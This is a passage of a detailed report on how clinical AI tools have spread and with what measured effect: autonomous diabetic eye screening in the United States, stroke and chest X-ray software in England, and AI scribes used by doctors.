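Diabetes can damage the blood vessels of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. This damage, diabetic retinopathy, affects about 30 per cent of people with diabetes and is a leading cause of preventable blindness among working-age adults. Treatment can save sight if a doctor finds the damage early, so guidelines recommend regular exams, often yearly. The diabetic eye exam was one of Balas and Boren's nine procedures, and 38 per cent of patients got it in 1997. The current American figure is less than two-thirds, according to Retinal Physician, a magazine for eye specialists.

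LumineticsCore, first sold as IDx-DR, lets patients have the exam at their ordinary clinic. A staff member photographs the back of each eye, and the software reports whether the patient has more than mild retinopathy. Patients who test positive go on to a specialist. Unlike CAD or the sepsis model, the software is autonomous, because no clinician reads the images before it gives a result.

The device's pivotal trial, the main study a company submits for authorisation, enrolled 900 patients in primary care, where the company intended the device to be used. The researchers registered their plan in advance, including tests of whether accuracy differed by race, ethnicity or sex. Sensitivity was 87.2 per cent and specificity 90.7 per cent. If 100 out of 1,000 patients had the disease, the device would find about 87 of them, miss 13, and wrongly flag about 84 of the 900 without it. Roughly half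 of the referrals would be false alarms, although those patients were due an eye exam anyway.

After the trial ended in 2017, the device went through the remaining stages quickly. The table's information on the trial and the guideline comes from *A reimbursement framework for artificial intelligence in healthcare*, which the device's inventor co-wrote.

| Event | Date | Time since clearance |
|---|---|---|
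| Pivotal trial ends | 2017 | |
| FDA clearance | April 2018 | |
| American Diabetes Association supports autonomous AI exams in its care standards | 2020 | About 2 years |
| Billing code 92229 takes effect | January 2021 | 2 years 9 months |

The organisation that sets the main quality measures for American health plans also changed its rules so that an AI eye exam counts towards a plan's score. The exam's billing code, 92229, was permanent, while Manatt found that every other AI code it examined was still temporary in 2023. Sexton and colleagues count a permanent code as coverage, so by their definition the eye exam did better than about seven in ten of the new devices they followed.

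The price took longer to settle. At first each regional Medicare contractor chose its own. The American Academy of Ophthalmology's *Medicare carrier underprices new AI screening code* reports that several agreed to the $54.51 the academy had recommended, while the contractor for Kentucky and Ohio set a lower price. The academy, eye doctors' main professional body, was arguing for better payment, whereas the radiologists' college had opposed the CAD law. Medicare then set a national rate of about $45. Wu and colleagues found that the median private insurer payment was $127.81.

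### How many patients have had it

Hutton (2024), in *Study examines the use of AI–based detection of diabetic retinopathy*, describes the most detailed count of use. Researchers searched the health records of 62 American healthcare organisations, which included nearly 5 million patients with diabetes. From 2021 to 2023, 154,136 of these patients had eye imaging. Of those, 3,440 had the AI exam, which is 2.2 per cent of those with imaging and about 0.09 per cent of all patients with diabetes.

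Use was also flat, at 58 per 100,000 patients with diabetes in 2021 and 58.6 in 2023, but Wu and colleagues describe exponential growth over nearly the same years. Both findings could be right, because Wu and colleagues' claims come from clinics of every kind, while the records come from 62 organisations that may have differed from the rest. The level of use is similar in both sources. If Wu and colleagues' 15,097 claims are 40 per cent of the national total, about 38,000 Americans had the exam by mid-2023, or 0.1 per cent of the some 38 million with diabetes.

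All patients with diabetes may be too broad a denominator, because those who already see an eye specialist don't need the AI exam. Even if only the third or so who miss their regular exam were eligible, and every AI exam went to one of them, the share examined with AI would still be under 0.3 per cent. By comparison, CAD was used on 27 per cent of Medicare mammograms five years after its clearance.

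More than 80 per cent of the patients who got the exam lived in the South, and almost half were Black, compared with about a quarter of patients who had other imaging. A few health systems probably account for much of the use, and they don't match the general pattern in Wu and colleagues' claims data, where AI was more common in richer, urban areas with academic hospitals.

Serif Health's figures for 2024 and 2025 don't separate out the eye exam, although its code, 92229, was arguably the most widely contracted of all the codes Pajerowski followed. The figures still allow a generous upper limit. If all of the nearly 17,000 patients in December 2025 had the eye exam, and the sample held only a tenth of the country's claims, the exam would reach about 2 million people a year, or 5 per cent of those with diabetes. The real figure must be far lower, because the sample also includes coronary flow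 analysis and 19 other groups of services. At the end of 2025, more than seven and a half years after clearance, the exam was still not in routine use, so the full lag is not yet known.

### Why so few clinics use it

The exam is a poor investment for a small practice. A hypothetical doctor with 1,500 patients might have about 165 with diabetes, of whom 55 miss their yearly eye exam. At Medicare's $45, photographing all 55 would bring in about $2,500 a year. If the camera cost $15,000, the practice would need six years to earn that back, not counting the software company's fees or the wages of the assistant who takes the pictures. Community health centres, which treat many of the patients who miss exams, often receive a flat payment per visit from Medicare and Medicaid, so the exam may bring them no extra money. By contrast, a mammography centre that bought CAD collected Medicare's fee on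 thousands of mammograms it was already performing.

Eyes On Eyecare's *Clinicians are under-utilizing this AI-based DR screening system* reports a similar explanation from researchers who reviewed EyeArt, a rival product. They blame modest fees and the cost of buying cameras and connecting the software to a clinic's computers. They also cite studies in which autonomous screening saved money overall. Those savings go largely to whoever would have paid for later treatment, while the clinic has to buy the camera.

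Medicare pays even less when a person reads the photographs, so a low price can't be the whole explanation for the AI exam's slow uptake. According to Eyes On Eyecare, Medicare paid $17.35 in 2023 for a reading by staff, $29.14 for one by a physician and $40.28 for the AI exam (Manatt's figure for the AI exam is $45.75). Yet in the records Hutton describes, remote reading by people grew by 185 per cent between 2021 and 2023, while the AI exam hardly grew. Clinics that already had a camera and an arrangement with human readers probably saw little reason to change.

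Remote reading of retinal images by people had also spread slowly. Retinal Physician's *Reimbursement for teleophthalmology for remote diabetic eye screening* found 11,603 remote screening encounters in a national claims database in 2011 and 33,392 in 2020. AI software replaces only the reading, which was already the cheap part of screening. Somebody in a primary care clinic still has to notice that the patient is due for an exam, find the time to take usable pictures, and arrange a referral if the result is positive.

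Getting usable images is difficult. In a study of a different AI system in Thailand's national screening programme, the software rejected 8 to 39 per cent of images for poor quality, and staff had trouble with lighting and internet connections. Patients whose images are unusable still have to see a specialist.

Patients benefit where clinics make the AI exam work. KFF Health News quotes the director of clinic operations at Tarzana Treatment Centers, an early adopter, calling the system "a godsend". One patient there used to take a bus to a specialist and wait a week for results. Stronger evidence comes from a randomised trial in young people with diabetes, in which everyone offered the AI exam at their clinic visit completed an eye exam, compared with 22 per cent of those referred to an eye specialist as usual. Few clinical algorithms have an impact assessment with so clear a result, so the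 exam is not held back by a lack of evidence that it reaches patients.

Buyers have reason to choose carefully among products. When researchers tested seven systems on 311,604 retinal images from American veterans, sensitivity ranged from 51 to 86 per cent. They published the results without naming the products, so clinics could not use them to choose one.

Some practical obstacles are shrinking, though clinics still have to find the staff time to run the exams. Retinal Physician's *DR screening integrated into Epic EMR* reports that Aeye Health, which makes the third autonomous system the FDA has cleared, now lets clinics order its exam and receive the result inside Epic's records. The company also designed its exam for portable cameras.

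England has screened most of its patients with diabetes without relying on AI. Its national programme, launched in 2003, photographs the eyes of 2.2 million people a year, about 83 per cent of those it invites, and trained people grade the pictures. By 2009–10, retinopathy was no longer the leading cause of certified blindness among England's working-age adults, for the first time in at least five decades. The United States has no equivalent programme that invites every patient and pays for the cameras.

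The task for AI is easier where such a programme exists, because the photographs already arrive in one place and the software only has to reduce the number that people read. Scotland adopted automated triage in 2011, seven years before the FDA cleared LumineticsCore, and Singapore has deployed its own system nationally. Most other programmes have not yet adopted such systems. A test of eight systems on about 200,000 English screening visits suggests that the share of cases human graders would no longer need to read varies widely by product, from 26 to 77 per cent.

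## Stroke and chest-scan software in hospitals

Hospitals already scan the brains of people with suspected strokes and X-ray the chests of people with a lasting cough. Unlike the AI eye exam, software that reads those images doesn't require a new camera or time for an extra test. About one in twenty of England's stroke hospitals used the stroke software in early 2020, and all of them did by summer 2024. Chest-scan software has spread more slowly, despite national funding. NHS England, which runs the country's health service, announced £21 million for it in June 2023 and expected hospitals to start using it that December. Three years after the announcement, about half of England's hospital trusts, the NHS organisations that run hospitals, had it.

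### From a scan to a specialist's phone

Most strokes happen when a clot blocks an artery in the brain. If the artery is large, a specialist can often remove the clot through a thin tube threaded up a blood vessel, a procedure called thrombectomy. Few hospitals can do this. In England, nearly three-quarters of stroke patients go first to the nearest hospital that can give clot-dissolving drugs (Nagaratnam, Neuhaus and colleagues, 2025, *Artificial intelligence imaging decision support for acute stroke treatment in England*). Most of these hospitals have no expert in reading brain scans, yet their staff have to notice the blockage, phone a specialist centre and send the patient on by ambulance.

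Without software, the specialist hears about a stroke patient only after a radiologist has read the scan. Stroke software analyses the CT images immediately and, if it finds a suspected blockage, texts the specialist while the local doctor is still looking at the scan. It is an assistive tool, because the specialist still has to open the images on a proper workstation and decide what to do.

In 2018 the FDA authorised the first program of this kind, ContaCT, through the De Novo route, creating a category that later stroke programs could enter through 510(k). Its maker, Viz.ai, submitted two studies. One compared the software with two neuroradiologists on 300 stored CT images, and the other, a clinical study, showed that it could alert a specialist sooner. Neither measured whether patients did better.

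*CATalyze-AI*, a study of two local stroke hospitals linked to one specialist centre, cites a sensitivity of 92.6 per cent and a specificity of 92.9 per cent for a rival product on scans taken with dye in the arteries. If 100 of every 1,000 patients scanned had a blocked large artery, the program would find 93 of them and wrongly flag 64 others. About six in ten alerts would be correct, compared with about one in eight for Epic's original sepsis model.

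### The American payment

Medicare began to pay extra for ContaCT on 1 October 2020. It was one of 13 technologies that CMS (2020), the agency that runs Medicare, approved that year for a temporary add-on to the fixed sum a hospital gets for each stay. According to the American College of Radiology's *CMS Releases Inpatient Final Rule*, the hospital gets the lesser of 65 per cent of the technology's cost and 65 per cent of the amount by which the stay's cost exceeds the usual payment, up to $1,040.

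Suppose a hospital uses the software on a stroke patient whose stay costs $30,000, and Medicare's usual payment is $29,000. Medicare adds $650 towards the $1,000 difference. If the stay costs $27,000, Medicare adds nothing. A mammography centre, by contrast, could count on a fee every time it used CAD.

The add-on lasted until 2022, according to *To pay or not to pay for artificial intelligence applications in radiology*. That year Medicare turned down two similar products, one that scores stroke damage on CT scans and one that flags clots in the lungs.

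The spread of stroke software in American hospitals is hard to measure because the claims databases that track coronary flow analysis and the AI eye exam don't capture it, and the American Hospital Association's survey covers AI for reading images only in general. Richwine and colleagues found that 73 per cent of hospitals using AI for image interpretation got it only from companies other than their electronic record supplier. These tools therefore mostly didn't come as a feature that hospitals could switch on in their record software, as the sepsis model did.

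Two studies show early use of Viz.ai's stroke software at specialist centres, but they can't be used to estimate a national adoption rate. *The implementation of an artificial intelligence-based software for large vessel occlusion stroke* (Akhter, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) describes a stroke centre that installed the software in July 2020, three months before the add-on began. The time from patients' arrival to the start of a thrombectomy was shorter afterwards. But the study compared 84 patients before with 138 after and had no comparison hospital, and one of its authors worked for Viz.ai. A large stroke network based in Charlotte, North Carolina, was using the software by January 2021, when Karamchandani, Helms and colleagues began checking its alerts against neuroradiologists' readings (*Automated detection of intracranial large vessel occlusions using Viz.ai software*, 2022).

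### England's stroke hospitals

England has much better data, because a national audit covers every hospital that admits stroke patients. Nagaratnam and colleagues used it to follow all 107 hospitals from 2019 to 2023. The researchers arranged for the program Brainomix 360 Stroke to be installed at 26 hospitals in four regional networks. The other 81 served as a comparison, although many bought stroke software on their own during the study.

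The table compares the 14 months before the evaluation hospitals had the software with 14 months when all of them did.

| | January 2019 to February 2020 | January 2022 to February 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation hospitals with AI by the end | 0 of 26 | 26 of 26 |
| Other hospitals with AI by the end | 5 of 81 | 56 of 81 |
| Thrombectomy rate, evaluation hospitals | 2.3% | 4.6% |
| Thrombectomy rate, other hospitals | 1.6% | 2.6% |
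| Clot-dissolving drugs, evaluation hospitals | 15.0% | 13.2% |
| Clot-dissolving drugs, other hospitals | 10.0% | 9.2% |

Across both groups, 5 of the 107 hospitals had stroke software in February 2020, and 82 (77 per cent) had it three years later. NHS England's *'Life-changing' AI support helping stroke patients get a second chance* (2025) reports that coverage became complete in summer 2024. Digital Health's *All 107 stroke centres in England using AI technology, says NHSE* (2024) counts 107 sites, while AuntMinnieEurope's *U.K. group shows how AI can assist in stroke intervention* counts 100 services that regularly admit stroke patients.

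From January 2022, every hospital in the evaluation had the software, but doctors used it for only 53.6 per cent of patients with strokes caused by a clot. Nagaratnam and colleagues had no data on why, though some hospitals may have required a doctor to send each scan to the software by hand. If the rate was the same at the other hospitals with the software, doctors used it for about 41 per cent of these patients nationally in early 2023, and would have just passed half once every hospital had it. So stroke software probably only just reached routine use in England, in 2023 or 2024.

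### What happened to thrombectomy rates

Thrombectomy doubled at the 26 evaluation hospitals, but it also rose by more than half elsewhere, so only part of the doubling can be due to the evaluation. The odds of getting a thrombectomy grew 1.24 times as much at the evaluation hospitals as at the rest (confidence interval 1.08 to 1.43). The evaluation hospitals treated 751 patients in the later 14 months, compared with about 610 if they had only kept pace with the others.

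The software's effect could be larger than that difference of about 140 patients, because 56 of the comparison hospitals had stroke software by the end. It could also be smaller, because the 26 hospitals were not chosen at random, and hospitals that join an evaluation often improve their stroke service in other ways at the same time. Doctors had also widened the rules on who could have a thrombectomy, and the pandemic fell between the two periods, but both of these affected every hospital.

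Within the evaluation hospitals, 5.9 per cent of patients whose scans went through the software had a thrombectomy, compared with 3.4 per cent of the others. After the researchers adjusted for age, severity and other differences, the odds ratio was 1.57. A second method of adjustment gave 1.29.

This comparison is less convincing than the one between hospitals. Patients whose scans went through the software tended to have worse strokes and to have been healthier beforehand, which makes them better candidates for thrombectomy. A doctor who already suspects a large blockage also has more reason to send the scan to the software. The figures for clot-dissolving drugs suggest that this selection was strong. Patients with AI-read scans got the drugs about twice as often as the others (17.7 per cent against 9.0), and adjustment barely changed the gap. But the evaluation hospitals' overall rate fell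 from 15.0 to 13.2 per cent after the software arrived. If the software had doubled the use of these drugs, the overall rate should have risen.

The most quoted result comes from 747 patients transferred to a specialist centre for thrombectomy. Their median time at the first hospital was 128 minutes with the software and 192 without. The same caution applies here, because clear-cut cases are probably transferred faster whatever software a hospital has. About 47 per cent of patients with AI-read scans left hospital with little or no disability, compared with 46 per cent of the others, and the same share died in both groups.

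The software read the scans of around 15,000 patients, 912 of whom had a thrombectomy. NHS England announced that all of the roughly 15,000 "directly benefitted" from the technology. Several of the researchers work for Brainomix, though the company's staff did not do the analysis. Still, hardly any clinical algorithm has had its impact assessed across a whole country, and the comparison between hospitals makes a modest real effect likely.

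### England's chest-scan fund, month by month

Chest software looks for signs of lung cancer and other problems, and can move suspicious X-rays to the front of the radiologist's queue. NHS England's AI Diagnostic Fund gave £21 million to 66 of the country's 124 acute hospital trusts, an average of about £318,000 each. The trusts belonged to 12 regional imaging networks, and each network chose one product for its members.

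*Procurement and early deployment of artificial intelligence tools for chest diagnostics* (Ramsay, Crellin and colleagues, 2025) reports on an evaluation that studied ten networks and followed three closely. *Implementing artificial intelligence in chest diagnostics for lung disease* (Ramsay, Herbert and colleagues, 2026) gives a fuller account of the same work.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| June 2023 | NHS England announces the fund |
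| November 2023 | Planned date for signing contracts |
| December 2023 | Planned start of use |
| March 2024 | One of the three closely followed networks signs, 4 months late |
| April or May 2024 | The first trusts start using the software |
| May 2024 | Another of the three signs, 6 months late |
| September 2024 | The last of the three signs, 10 months late |
| November 2024 | 24 of 66 trusts use it |
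| June 2025 | 43 of 66 trusts use it |
| July 2026 | 64 trusts use it |

In June 2025, about a year and a half after contracting was due to finish, 23 of the 66 trusts were still not using the tools. The share of trusts using them reached half between November 2024 and June 2025, so the median wait from the announcement was 17 to 24 months. That is quick for this field, but the trusts already had funding and products that regulators had accepted.

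The July 2026 count comes from Civil Service World's *Healing 'pilotitis'* (2026), which also reports that AI now supports one in three chest X-rays in England. If trusts with the software take an average number of X-rays, they use it on about two-thirds of them. Part of the remaining third is left out deliberately, since some networks planned to run the software only on X-rays ordered by family doctors, or only on patients over a certain age. The software has not reached routine use when measured across all chest X-rays.

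### What took the time

Testing the software's accuracy caused very little of the delay. Suppliers had to show that they met the rules on medical devices, data protection and security before they could bid. The work that followed was mostly administrative, and staff did much of it on top of their normal jobs during a busy winter.

Each network formed a panel of radiologists, IT staff and managers to write a specification and score the bids. Each network received four to nine bids, and some panel members felt they didn't know enough about AI to tell the bids apart. Sixteen suppliers competed in the networks studied, and two won. Losing suppliers asked for explanations, alleged bias and in some cases brought legal challenges.

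Signing also took several extra weeks because a network could pick a product but had no authority to sign a contract for its trusts. Some networks had one trust sign and asked the rest to adopt the same contract, while in others every trust did its own paperwork.

Then each trust had to approve the software under its own safety and data rules. Trusts used different forms, many wouldn't accept another trust's forms, and some committees met rarely. One trust avoided these delays by having its clinical safety officer go through the hazards during a long project meeting.

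The software also had to work with the systems that store scans and manage the radiologists' queue. These differ from trust to trust, so engineers often had to repeat the connection at each one. One network that already used the same systems everywhere could connect the software once. Another took the fund as an opportunity to move its trusts onto one system, which delayed this product but may help with the next one.

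Many trusts first tested the software on real scans without using its results in patient care. Suppliers trained a few staff, who then trained their colleagues. Staff had to learn to read each X-ray themselves before looking at the AI's result. To get the funding, trusts also had to submit baseline figures on their chest services, which many struggled to compile from separate databases.

Trusts with a dedicated project manager got through all this more easily, but only some had one. Angus Ramsay, who led the research, told Digital Health that the main problem was that clinical staff were already very busy.

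Nuffield Trust's *Evaluation of AI in chest diagnostics* (2026) covers the evaluation's next phase, which looked at the software in use. Where the researchers could measure it, the software moved about 90 per cent of X-rays with a high suspicion of cancer up the queue, and these were more likely to be dealt with within 24 hours. Staff generally liked the software, but other results varied from trust to trust. Follow-up rose in some and fell in others, and the researchers couldn't tell why. The software was found to be cost-effective because total costs fell slightly, but the gain in patients' health was negligible. One trust had to stop using its tool when the supplier went bankrupt.

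### Faster reports without faster diagnoses

LungIMPACT, a randomised trial at five trusts, tested the main idea behind the purchase, that reading suspicious X-rays first would speed up cancer diagnosis. It ran from July 2023 to December 2024 and covered 93,326 chest X-rays that family doctors had requested for 86,945 patients, according to University Hospitals Birmingham's *AI driven technology does not speed up lung cancer diagnosis*. The trial changed only the order in which radiologists saw the X-rays.

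UCLH Biomedical Research Centre's *AI-driven prioritisation of abnormal chest X-rays* gives the main results.

| Median time | With AI ordering | Without |
|---|---|---|
| X-ray to radiologist's report | 34 hours | 47 hours |
| X-ray to fast-track CT scan | 6 days | 7 days |
| X-ray to any CT scan | 53 days | 53 days |
| X-ray to lung cancer diagnosis | 44 days | 46 days |

The report came 13 hours sooner, which was about 1 per cent of a 46-day wait. The two-day difference in time to diagnosis was not statistically significant among the 558 patients who had lung cancer, and neither was the one-day difference in time to fast-track scans. Doctors did not find cancers at an earlier stage or start treatment sooner.

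Nick Woznitza, who led the trial, said "the bottleneck isn't the reporting". After the report, someone has to tell the patient, book a CT scan, find a clinic slot and put the case before a meeting of specialists. NHS guidance calls for a CT scan within 72 hours of a suspicious X-ray, and only 477 patients in the trial got one that fast.

Woznitza, Smith and colleagues (2026) conclude in *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway* that hospitals should not use AI to reorder X-rays from family doctors. Eight of the ten networks that Ramsay and colleagues studied had bought software to prioritise scans. When the X-ray trial's results came out in March 2026, well over half of the funded trusts were already using the software.

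Using the software as a second reader might help more, but the trial did not test this. In 53 of the 558 cancers, the software flagged the X-ray and the radiologist's report did not. Those patients waited a median of 106 days for a diagnosis, compared with 38 when both flagged something. But the software and the radiologists disagreed on 28,261 X-rays, so reviewing every disagreement would mean more than 500 reviews for each of those 53 cancers. About a quarter of the reviews led to a finding that needed action, though not necessarily cancer.

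Less than three months after the trial's results, the government promised £20 million to extend chest X-ray software to every trust in England by 2029. The Department of Health and Social Care announced the funding in *AI to speed up cancer diagnosis for millions of NHS patients* (2026), which credits the software with a faster diagnosis or all-clear for more than 4 million patients. The NHS takes about 7 million chest X-rays a year, so this figure appears to count everyone whose X-ray the software read. The department also reports that analysing scans now takes four days on average, compared with eight previously for the most complex cases. These data are early, and the announcement doesn't compare them with data from trusts without the software.

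### Why stroke software spread faster

The gap in adoption speed between stroke and chest-scan software is smaller than it first looks. In three years, stroke software went from 5 to 77 per cent of England's stroke hospitals, and chest software reached about half of trusts. But 56 stroke hospitals outside the evaluation had software by February 2023, most of them without the kind of dedicated national fund that chest software needed. Even with more money, the government does not expect chest software to reach every trust until 2029.

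Urgency is probably the biggest reason. According to NHS England, every 20 minutes of delay before a thrombectomy cuts the chance of a full recovery by around 1 per cent. Doctors can therefore see why an hour matters in stroke care, while 13 hours matter much less to someone who will wait six weeks for a diagnosis.

Stroke and chest X-ray alerts also differ in what happens next. A stroke alert reaches someone who can immediately decide whether to transfer the patient for one well-tested procedure. A flagged chest X-ray could mean cancer, an infection, a collapsed lung or a misplaced feeding tube, and each needs a different response. For suspected cancer, several departments have to act in turn, and the software doesn't speed up any of them.

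Stroke doctors had also already organised themselves around transfers, and the software suited this arrangement by giving local and specialist teams the same images at the same time. The link between software and thrombectomy was much stronger at local hospitals (odds ratio 2.34) than at specialist centres (1.28), as one would expect if the software mainly makes up for missing expertise. Installing the software isn't enough if the hospitals aren't connected. In the *CATalyze-AI* study, every hospital already had the program, but until November 2023 the local hospitals' alerts didn't reach the specialist centre.

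Payment explains less here than it did for mammography software. English hospitals get no fee per scan for stroke or chest-scan software, so fees can't explain the difference in uptake between the two. In the United States, the add-on payment may have persuaded some hospitals to buy, but it was temporary and uncertain, and at least one hospital had installed the software before the payment began.

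Stroke software can help only once a patient has been scanned. In 2024–25 the median time from the start of symptoms to arrival at hospital was 4 hours and 11 minutes, 11 minutes longer than the year before, according to the national stroke audit (SSNAP, 2025). In 2023–24, when most of England's stroke hospitals already had the software, 3.9 per cent of stroke patients had a thrombectomy, although about 15 per cent were probably eligible.

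## AI scribes and chatbots used by clinicians

The typical English NHS trust took 17 to 24 months to start using chest-scan software that the government had already agreed to pay for. Without a government fund to pay for them, AI scribes took about as long to reach most American hospitals that use Epic's records system, counting from 2023, when the current kind of scribe went on sale.

An ambient scribe is software that listens to a consultation, often through the doctor's phone, and drafts the visit note within moments. It uses a large language model, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The clinician reads, corrects and signs the draft. Without a scribe, clinicians type most notes themselves. UCLA Health's *UCLA study finds AI scribes may reduce documentation time* reports that doctors often spend two hours on paperwork for every hour with patients.

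Scribes don't need FDA clearance because the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 removed administrative software from the U.S. legal definition of a medical device. The Act also removed some software that advises clinicians, provided they can check the reasons for the advice themselves. A scribe writes a note and leaves the diagnosis to the doctor, so strictly speaking it isn't a clinical algorithm. The FDA judges other products mainly by the purpose the seller intends, so a general chatbot that its maker doesn't market for diagnosis or treatment usually stays outside device review, even if many doctors use it for that. Neither scribes nor chatbots need a billing code, since the doctor bills for the visit as before.

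### How many doctors use AI

The American Medical Association (AMA), the largest organisation of American doctors, has surveyed physicians about AI three times. It questioned 1,081 physicians in August 2023, and Healthcare Innovation's *AMA Survey* (2025) reports 1,183 responses to the second survey, which ended in November 2024. The third ran from 15 January to 2 February 2026 and reached 1,692 physicians. Of these, 1,342 answered the main question, about which listed tasks they currently used AI for in their practice. The AMA's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026) gives the results.

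| Answer | 2023 | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses AI for at least one listed task | 38% | 48% | 72% |
| Unsure which AI tools the practice offers | not offered | 18% | 9% |
| No use | 62% | 34% | 19% |

The AMA press release *AI usage among doctors doubles as confidence in technology grows* puts AI use among doctors in 2026 at over 80 per cent, which combines the 72 per cent who named a task with the 9 per cent who were unsure. Excluding the unsure group, use still nearly doubled in two and a half years. The survey's list of tasks also grew from 15 to 17, which gave doctors more chances to tick one, and the 2026 wave counted people who had not finished the questionnaire. The AMA warns that these changes limit comparison between waves.

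Doctors' use of AI for summaries of medical research and standards of care rose fastest, from 13 per cent in 2024 to 39 per cent in 2026. Use for billing codes, charts or visit notes, the category closest to scribes, rose from 21 to 28 per cent. Only 17 per cent used AI to help with diagnosis, up from 12 per cent.

Doximity, a professional network for doctors that also offers AI tools, surveyed 3,151 physicians in two rounds. The share using AI rose from 47 per cent in April 2025 to 63 per cent in January 2026, according to TechTarget, and Doximity reported that 37 per cent across both rounds used it at least daily. By August more than 65 per cent used it daily or weekly, according to *Physicians want compensation boost from AI productivity gains* (Hughes, 2026). *Despite concerns, AI becomes daily fixture in physician workflows* (Vaidya, 2026), published on 12 November, describes a survey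 in which more than half used it every day. Many used it to review medical literature and make clinical decisions, though they worried about its accuracy and its effect on trainees.

These figures may be too high. eMarketer's *Frequency of AI Use in Clinical Practice Among US Physicians* (2026) notes that respondents to the earlier rounds were not a representative sample of American doctors. Wolters Kluwer's *Clinical AI tool adoption is rapidly growing*, also from a seller of clinical software, reports a similar result, with 52 per cent of doctors using generative AI daily in 2026. The share using AI several times a day rose from 10 per cent in 2025 to 38 per cent. The level of use is uncertain, but every survey shows a steep rise.

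### In how many visits

None of these surveys measures the share of visits in which doctors use a scribe, and neither do counts of hospitals. *Ambient AI Tool Adoption in US Hospitals and Associated Factors* (2026) examined 2,784 hospitals that use Epic's record system and found that 62 per cent had adopted a scribe by mid-2025. Larger, non-profit and financially stronger hospitals were more likely to have adopted one. The record system is also becoming the sales channel for scribes, as it did for the sepsis model. Epic released its own scribe in February 2026, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's AI scribe goes live*.

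Use per visit is much lower. Vanderbilt University's health system offered a scribe to more than 2,400 clinicians on a single day, 15 January 2025, and by 31 March clinicians were using it for 20.1 per cent of visit notes (Wright, Nall and colleagues, 2026, *Enterprise-wide simultaneous deployment of ambient scribe technology*). In a randomised trial at UCLA, *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025), doctors given one scribe used it in 33.5 per cent of visits, and those given another used it in 29.5 per cent. In a study of more than 1,800 scribe users at five academic health systems, only 32 per cent used the scribe in more than half of their visits, according to Mass General Brigham's *AI Scribes Linked to Modest Reductions in Electronic Health Record Use*.

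Use has been higher at the University of Wisconsin's health system. *A Pragmatic Randomized Controlled Trial of Ambient Artificial Intelligence* (Afshar and Baumann, 2026) reports median use of 71 per cent of notes in the system's own trial. The 66 clinicians in that trial had agreed to use the scribe and finished the training, so they were probably keener than most. But the system later gave it to 556 clinicians, who used it for 64.2 per cent of eligible notes, which is routine use among those who have the tool. The system plans to reach 800 clinicians. If the other 244 have no scribe yet and write as many notes as the rest, the scribe covers about 45 per cent of the whole group's eligible notes.

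In mid-2025, 62 per cent of Epic hospitals had adopted scribes. If every clinician in those hospitals had a scribe and used it for a third of visits, as at UCLA, scribes would have drafted about a fifth of the notes in Epic hospitals. The true share was probably lower, because few hospitals give every clinician a scribe at once. It has surely risen since, but there is no good evidence yet that scribes have reached routine use nationally.

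### Time saved, burnout and errors

AI scribes saved far more time in an early simulation study than they have in real clinics. In *Evaluating the impact of artificial intelligence scribes on clinical documentation*, writing notes took 36.3 per cent of a simulated consultation by hand and 11.2 per cent with a scribe.

The UCLA trial randomly assigned 238 doctors in 14 specialties to Microsoft's DAX Copilot, a rival called Nabla or their usual way of working for two months from November 2024. The Wisconsin trial started its 66 clinicians on a scribe in three waves, in random order, and those still waiting served as the comparison group. The five-system study compared scribe users with 6,770 colleagues who had no scribe, and was not randomised. *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting*, a pilot at a medical group in Hawaii, compared the same doctors before and after they got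 a scribe.

| Study | Time saved on notes |
|---|---|
| Simulation | 69% |
| Hawaii pilot, frequent users only | 13.6 minutes a day |
| Five health systems | 16 minutes per 8 hours of scheduled patient time (10%) |
| Wisconsin trial | About 20 minutes per 8-hour day |
| UCLA trial, Nabla | 9.5% per note |
| UCLA trial, DAX Copilot | 1.7% per note, could be chance |

Doctors using Nabla spent 41 seconds less on each note than before the trial, but doctors without a scribe also got 18 seconds faster, so the scribe saved about 23 seconds. Without a comparison group, it would have appeared to save all 41. Doctors also overestimate the gain. In Hawaii, most reported saving hours a week on work outside clinic time, while the record system's logs showed a saving of 13.6 minutes a day on notes.

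The averages are small partly because doctors so often left the scribe off. If Nabla's whole gain came from the 29.5 per cent of visits in which doctors used it, it saved about 80 seconds on each of those notes. In the five-system study, those who used a scribe in more than half of visits cut their documentation time by three times as much as the average user, although doctors whom the scribe suits best would also use it most. Users had about half a visit more per week, which brought in only $167 a month per clinician.

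The evidence on burnout is better than the evidence on time. *Use of Ambient AI Scribes to Reduce Administrative Burden and Professional Burnout*, a before-and-after study, found that the share of clinicians reporting burnout fell from 51.9 to 38.8 per cent after 30 days. The UCLA comparison group showed the weakness of that design, and the Hawaii pilot found no significant change. But both randomised trials point the same way. Burnout scores at UCLA were about 7 per cent better with either scribe. Consultant360 reports that in Wisconsin the share of clinicians with high work exhaustion fell from 56 to 35 per cent, while professional fulfilment, the other main measure, did not improve significantly. Doctors know whether they are using a scribe, so some of the benefit may come from expecting it.

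Rebecca Mishuris, senior author of the five-system study, thinks the time saved is too small to explain the whole fall in burnout. A likelier explanation is that the work becomes less draining. Clinicians interviewed in Wisconsin described feeling less mental load and being more attentive to patients, and nearly all said they would be disappointed or would consider leaving if the hospital took the scribe away. This demand from doctors, which CAD never had, gives hospitals a reason to buy scribes. Wisconsin also paid for its AI scribes out of savings, cutting costs by $4.4 million as the number of clinicians using remote human scribes fell from 250 to 35.

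Doctors at UCLA reported that clinically significant errors appeared in the drafts "occasionally", most often omissions and wrong pronouns. They recorded one mild patient safety event. The Wisconsin team had a language model rate 7,966 notes for accuracy, and the average was 4.44 out of 5. This is weaker evidence than ratings by human readers would be. Professional coders compared 6,110 notes with the diagnoses billed and scored the scribe's notes 6.9 out of 10, against 5.9 for notes clinicians wrote themselves. Neither trial set out to measure patients' health.

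Both trials appeared in late 2025, after 62 per cent of Epic hospitals had adopted a scribe. Before then, hospitals had only the vendors' own evidence, simulations and small pilots, and *Clinician Experiences With Ambient Scribe Technology to Assist With Documentation Burden* describes the results available in early 2025 as mixed. A review of 23 studies cited in *Beyond Time Saved* found a moderate cut in documentation work, but most of the research is still low quality. So scribes, like Epic's sepsis model, came into wide use before their impact had been independently assessed, though clinicians are supposed to check every draft. Afshar and Baumann point out that the vendor can also update a scribe without telling anyone, so their team tested for sudden changes in its performance during the trial and found none.

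### Chatbots that no hospital had to buy

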